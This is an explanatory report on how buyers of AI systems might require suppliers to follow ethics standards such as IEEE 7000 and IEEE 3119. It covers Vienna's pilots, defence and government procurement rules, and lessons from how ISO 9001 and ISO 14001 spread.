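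The chain could also skip the paperwork and write a requirement for the product, such as the 90% threshold for applicants with caring gaps, which is easier to test than a process. But it can write that requirement only if it already knows that caring gaps are a problem, and the workshops are a way of finding out. A sensible contract would therefore require the register early, and then require the software to meet the register's thresholds in its final test and again after every major update.

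Requiring suppliers to follow the standard works best for custom-built software. If a buyer chooses a finished product, it is too late for the supplier to consult people before designing it. The buyer can ask whether a value register already exists, but a supplier that writes one for the sale is documenting decisions it made for other reasons.

### IEEE 3119, a standard for buyers

The IEEE has a standard for organisations that buy AI, but it is not part of the 7000 series. IEEE 3119-2025, *Standard for the Procurement of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision Systems*, came out on 23 May 2025 (IEEE, 2025). It has 177 pages, and one reseller sells it for $172 before tax.

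The draft had five processes. The IEEE Standards Association's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* explains that the working group added a sixth, on preparing the solicitation, to the published version. The examples in the table show how the supermarket chain might apply the processes.

| Process | Example for the hiring software |
|---|---|
| Problem definition | Find out whether slow hiring comes from too many CVs or too few recruiters |
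| Solicitation preparation | Write requirements on data, transparency and oversight into the tender |
| Vendor evaluation | Check whether the bidder has anyone responsible for AI risks |
| Solution evaluation | Test the software on old applications |
| Contract negotiation | Agree on thresholds, access to records and remedies |
| Contract monitoring | Repeat the tests after updates and act on the results |

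The added process is the natural place for a buyer to ask for IEEE 7000. The buyer would then use contract monitoring to check that the supplier followed the standard.

The standard also contains more than 26 tools, according to its working group's chair, Gisele Waters. She and Cari Miller, who helped develop it, discussed it in November 2025 on a podcast by NASPO, an association of US state procurement officials. Miller described a city, which she recalled was in Tennessee, that put AI sensors on its rubbish trucks to find potholes. The sensors also began to report homeless encampments, which nobody had intended. A buyer that tested the system only on delivery could easily have missed this.

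Miller also warned buyers against leaving every safeguard to the vendor. If software wrongly rejects an applicant, for example, the employer needs its own procedure for correcting the mistake, and a contract requiring the supplier to follow IEEE 7000 doesn't create one.

#### The link to IEEE 7000

Waters had worked on IEEE 7000 before she agreed to lead the procurement project, which the Standards Board approved in September 2021. In the IEEE Standards Association's *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement in a New IEEE Standard*, she wrote that both standards would draw on the principles of *Ethically Aligned Design*. The project began with 48 interested people from twelve countries. Its original scope, given on the Association's project page, also covered software that governments build themselves.

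The two standards fit together well in theory, since a buyer could use 3119 and its supplier could use 7000. But the IEEE does little to connect them in its marketing. Its list of frameworks that 3119 aligns with includes the EU's AI Act, NIST's framework, Japan's AI guidelines and ISO/IEC 42001, but not IEEE 7000. A buyer who learns about AI procurement from that list may never hear of IEEE 7000.

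#### Tests and adoption

The working group wanted to test its draft in a "regulatory sandbox", a setting where an agency can try out a new procedure under looser legal constraints. According to Sumability's *New IEEE Standard Aims to Strengthen AI Procurement with Sandbox Testing Approach*, which summarises an article on the project, the group talked to 12 agencies. Only two looked promising, an EU agency and a consortium of British local governments, and both needed lengthy approvals. Ground News' *What to Look Out For When Acquiring AI Systems* mentions that the group later found a partner, but no results of a full trial seem to be public.

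It was hard to find a public agency to try the draft, which is not encouraging for a standard meant for such agencies. But the agencies may have hesitated more because of the legal risk of experimenting on real purchases than because of the draft itself.

The clearest sign of adoption since publication comes from Australia. Staff of the Queensland Ambulance Service took the IEEE's four-to-five-hour online course on 3119, then recommended that the service's executive committee adopt the standard as a foundation for its AI and procurement practices. The source, a customer testimonial in the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE Responsible Procurement of AI Training*, doesn't mention the committee's decision.

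P7024, an unfinished project in the 7000 series, could also matter to buyers. It covers forensic technology, which police forces and crime laboratories buy and which can help send someone to prison. If finished, the standard could give these buyers a specific requirement to put in a tender, and defence lawyers would have a strong interest in checking whether the supplier had met it.

### Who asks for IEEE 7000

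The table shows how several likely sources of demand treat the standard. None of them requires it of suppliers.

| Institution | Document | Status of IEEE 7000 |
|---|---|---|
| City of Vienna | Digital agenda | The city applies it to its own portal |
| City of Vienna | Digitalisation strategy for the administration | Absent |
| European Defence Agency | White paper on trustworthy AI | Recommended, through value-based engineering |
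| NATO | Catalogue of standards | Listed |
| Australian government | Model contract clauses for AI | Apparently absent |
| UK government | Procurement note on AI | Apparently absent |

#### Vienna

Vienna, which earned a CertifAIEd mark in 2021, has made the strongest public commitment to the method. Under point 48 of its digital agenda, it applies the basics of value-based engineering within the city administration, starting with two pilot projects on mein.wien, its online portal for residents. Stadt Wien's *Digitale Agenda Wien 2030* (2025), a progress report, describes a three-day workshop in October 2024 where more than 15 of the city's own experts, from fields such as data protection, health and social affairs, identified about 200 "value constellations" based on IEEE 7000. The city planned to turn these into system requirements.

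This is real use by a large public body, and most standards in the series lack evidence of that. But the report mentions no residents at the workshop, although they use the portal. It also mentions no suppliers or tenders in connection with the method.

Another entry in the same report shows that Vienna is far from requiring the standard. The city wants to use vehicles that scan number plates to catch parking offenders from the end of 2026, and will choose the provider through a tender. The report says the system will comply with data protection law and a person will check each violation. It doesn't mention value-based engineering, although the method would be well suited to a system that records where thousands of people park.

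Vienna's digitalisation strategy for its administration (Stadt Wien, 2024) doesn't mention IEEE 7000. It tells departments to use existing platforms and standards, but the aim is to make the city's IT less complex. It also describes adapting the city's procedures to fit products already on the market as sensible in many cases. This may save money, but it gives the city fewer chances to influence a design from the start.

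Vienna also aims for at least one certification against IEEE 7000, according to Wikipedia's article on Spiekermann's method. There is no established scheme for this certification, so the city may have to help create one. Other buyers could then ask bidders for the same certificate.

#### Defence

The same article cites a European Defence Agency white paper, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, which recommends value-based engineering for the design of all systems. However, the agency mainly helps EU countries cooperate, and national ministries sign most of the contracts for weapons and software. The recommendation binds a supplier only when a ministry writes it into a contract, and no ministry seems to have announced doing so.

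NATO's online catalogue has listed IEEE 7000 since December 2024. The entry gives basic details, such as a description, a version number and a link, but no instruction to use the standard. The listing makes the standard easier for procurement officers to find, but companies can sell to NATO without using it.

#### Australia, Britain and the United States

Other governments write their own conditions for AI suppliers. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency offers model clauses that agencies can copy into contracts, on matters such as a seller's duty to disclose its use of AI. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's Procurement Policy Note 017 contains suggested questions for finding out whether bidders use AI in their bids or services. IEEE 7000 does not seem to appear in either document.

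Buyers can require AI products to reflect particular values, as the US federal government does. Under an executive order, federal agencies may buy only large language models that follow what the order calls "Unbiased AI Principles", and the White House budget office set out detailed requirements in December 2025, as Morgan Lewis' *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026) explains. The government chose these values itself, so a supplier could follow IEEE 7000 perfectly and still lose the sale.

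California's governor also signed an order on 30 March 2026 that gave two state departments 120 days to publish new certification requirements for AI vendors. NationGraph's *California's AI Procurement Clock Ran Out and the RFPs Started Pouring In* reports that tenders followed once the 120 days ended on 28 July. If the state enforces its requirements, suppliers will spend their compliance budgets on meeting them before they consider a standard that no customer has mentioned.

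Private buyers are harder to assess because they rarely publish their contracts. The training company ibis acam paid for software that its consultants developed with IEEE 7000, but it isn't clear whether the company asked for the method or whether the consultants, who promote it, suggested it.

### What happened with ISO 9001 and ISO 14001

Some buyers do require suppliers to follow two older standards, ISO 9001 and ISO 14001. ISO 9001 covers how an organisation manages quality, and ISO 14001 covers how it manages its effects on the environment. Like IEEE 7000, both are process standards, so a factory can hold an ISO 14001 certificate and still pollute more than a neighbouring factory.

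Buyers helped to spread both. By the end of 2003, more than 560,000 sites in 152 countries were certified under the ISO 9000 series, which includes ISO 9001. A popular explanation was that European companies had adopted the standard first and then demanded it from suppliers abroad, who passed the demand on to their own suppliers. Charles Corbett (2006) tested this explanation in *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* by surveying more than 5,000 firms in nine countries, and the answers were consistent with it.

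In 1999, Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to set up environmental management systems based on ISO 14001, with deadlines in 2002 and 2003. A parts maker that sold most of its output to these two companies could hardly refuse, so the buyers could enforce the standard without a law.

#### Did certified firms do better?

Companies that adopted ISO 9001 did better than similar companies on several measures, though the reasons are disputed. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared the two groups in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian firms. Adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The benefits were clearer for the business than for worker safety, which is a little discouraging for anyone who hopes that a process standard will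 protect people.

A firm may grow after certification without working any better. In *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, Ann Terlaak and Andrew King (2006) followed American factories over 11 years. Factories grew faster after certification, but improvements in their operations didn't account for the growth. More likely, the certificate reassured buyers who knew little about the factory. If IEEE 7000 worked the same way, suppliers could gain customers from it without making fairer products.

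The environmental evidence is more hopeful. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 US facilities that the law treats as major sources of air pollution. Those with ISO 14001 certificates reduced their emissions faster than the others. The result held after the researchers accounted for past emissions and the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek a certificate. Without random assignment, the study cannot completely rule out that possibility, but it suggests that a process standard can help people who have no contract with the company, such as a factory's neighbours.

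Customers also affect how seriously a certified firm takes a standard. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor (2006) surveyed ISO 9000-certified firms in China for *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*. The firms' effort to follow the standard varied with what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties the firms expected. This is a good reason for a buyer of hiring software to read the Value Register rather than just file it.

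#### Would IEEE 7000 spread the same way?

ISO 9001 had two advantages over IEEE 7000. Certification bodies around the world were ready to check suppliers, so a buyer could demand a certificate without hiring an expert. Buyers also had a selfish reason to care, because a car maker that receives faulty brakes has to recall its cars. But a supermarket may never notice if its hiring software rejects good applicants who took time off work to care for someone, and the applicants bear most of the harm.

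Buyers can demand a standard even when a supplier's failures mostly harm other people, as Ford and General Motors did when they required ISO 14001 despite suppliers' pollution mostly harming others. But both are famous brands that face public criticism for pollution, and a few such companies dominated their industry. IEEE 7000 would probably need a similar group of large, visible buyers.

*Governing AI through ethical standards* (Graeme Auld, Ashley Casovan and colleagues, 2022) compares AI ethics standards with earlier private schemes and describes three ways companies and campaigners use such schemes. They may try to *oppose and fend off* regulation with a milder private alternative, *engage and push* governments to adopt the standard they prefer, or *lead and inspire* by changing what people think good practice means.

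Certified timber illustrates two of these. Environmental groups and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council in 1993, after governments had failed to agree on a binding forest treaty. The council changed expectations of what a responsible timber company does. The American forest industry soon started its own programme, which many campaigners saw as a softer substitute. Retailers then became important. Home Depot, for instance, announced in 1999 that it would give preference to certified wood.

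Auld and his colleagues think that AI ethics standards mostly fit the "engage and push" pattern. In their view, early standards may gain a lasting advantage, because switching is a nuisance once buyers have written a standard into their forms and trained their staff. Auld and his colleagues also expect scandals, changing demands and local differences to keep producing new standards.

IEEE 7000 came early, but that helps little if buyers don't build the standard into their routines. Lawmakers in several US states have since chosen NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as their examples of good practice, so these competitors may now have the advantage that IEEE 7000 should have gained from its early start. Auld and his colleagues predict a stream of new standards, which would make this worse, since a procurement officer who faces a dozen similar documents will tend to pick the one that colleagues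 already use.

### What holds buyers back

#### Public buyers with little expertise

Hickok argues in *Public procurement of artificial intelligence systems* that public bodies often buy AI without robust checks or monitoring. In 2013, for example, Michigan's unemployment agency signed a $47 million contract for a system that included automated fraud detection. Over the next two years, the system wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people of fraud. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology*, few people examined how the agency had negotiated and structured that contract, even when the state bought a replacement that will cost about $78 million over ten years.

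A team using IEEE 7000 might well have asked what happens if an error in the system leads to a false accusation, and then required a person to review each case before the agency sent a letter. But an agency has to want that review and pay for the staff. One that hopes to save money through automation may not insist on a process that is likely to lead to more hiring.

Some purchases also happen without a tender. Waters warned in the NASPO interview that free pilots can be dangerous, because once an agency has built a vendor's product into its work, the product is hard to remove. By the time the agency signs a paid contract, it has lost most of its power to add conditions.

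#### Suppliers that can say no

A buyer's threat to leave a supplier works only if the buyer has an alternative. Vienna runs about 1,300 applications, and in Himpele (2026), *Digitale Souveränität und öffentliche Infrastrukturen*, its chief information officer explains how much the city depends on the companies that supply them. Without regular updates from the manufacturer, software becomes a security problem after three months. The city could hardly stop using its main office software if the manufacturer refused to produce a Value Register.

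Smaller suppliers depend more on each customer, so they would be more willing to agree. However, Himpele notes that they already struggle with the scale of the city's needs and with certifications and security standards. A $23,000 process is a minor expense on a contract worth millions but could use up the profit on a $100,000 one. A city that required IEEE 7000 of everyone might lose small suppliers without changing the large ones.

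Buyers could deal with both problems by acting together. If fifty cities put the same clause in their tenders, a large company would find the clause much harder to ignore, and a small company could satisfy all the cities with one register, provided it sold them the same product.

#### Rules against favouring one standard

To keep bidding fair under EU procurement law, a public authority that refers to a standard in its technical specifications must generally add "or equivalent" and accept other proof that a bid meets the same requirements. The requirements must also be proportionate and relate to what the authority is buying.

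A Dutch province once issued a tender for coffee with the Max Havelaar fair trade label. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that the tender broke procurement rules, partly because the province should have spelled out the criteria behind the label instead of naming it. A 2014 directive now allows authorities to require labels under certain conditions, but they must still accept equivalent labels.

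IEEE 7000 is fairly well suited to tenders. It is an international standard with an ISO number, and a team applies it to a particular system, so its link to the purchase is clearer than that of a general company policy. An authority could ask for "IEEE 7000 or an equivalent process", but a bidder might then offer a completed self-assessment list as the equivalent. To reject it safely, the authority needs to have stated what counts as equivalent, such as records of consultation with the people affected, a ranking of values that managers have signed, and requirements that can be traced to those values.

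A tender that spells all this out contains most of what matters in IEEE 7000, and bidders could satisfy it without using the standard. That is fine for the people the product affects, but it weakens any claim that procurement makes suppliers follow IEEE 7000 itself. Private companies, by contrast, can usually require a particular standard.

#### Whether buyers should regulate at all

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, concludes in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and in related work on "digital regulation by contract" that procurement is not the right regulator of technology and lacks the best tools. He would rather have mandatory requirements and an independent authority to oversee the public sector's use of digital technology. Governments may be moving in that direction. In *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, he highlights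 a UN working group's finding that states are increasingly replacing voluntary guidelines with binding laws on AI and human rights.

His objection is strongest where the buyer and the people affected want different things. Michigan's agency was the customer, and the unemployed people it accused had no say in the contract. An applicant whom the supermarket's software rejects has no say in that contract either. If the chain doesn't enforce its clause on the Value Register, perhaps because it wants the software before the Christmas rush, she usually has no right to enforce it herself.
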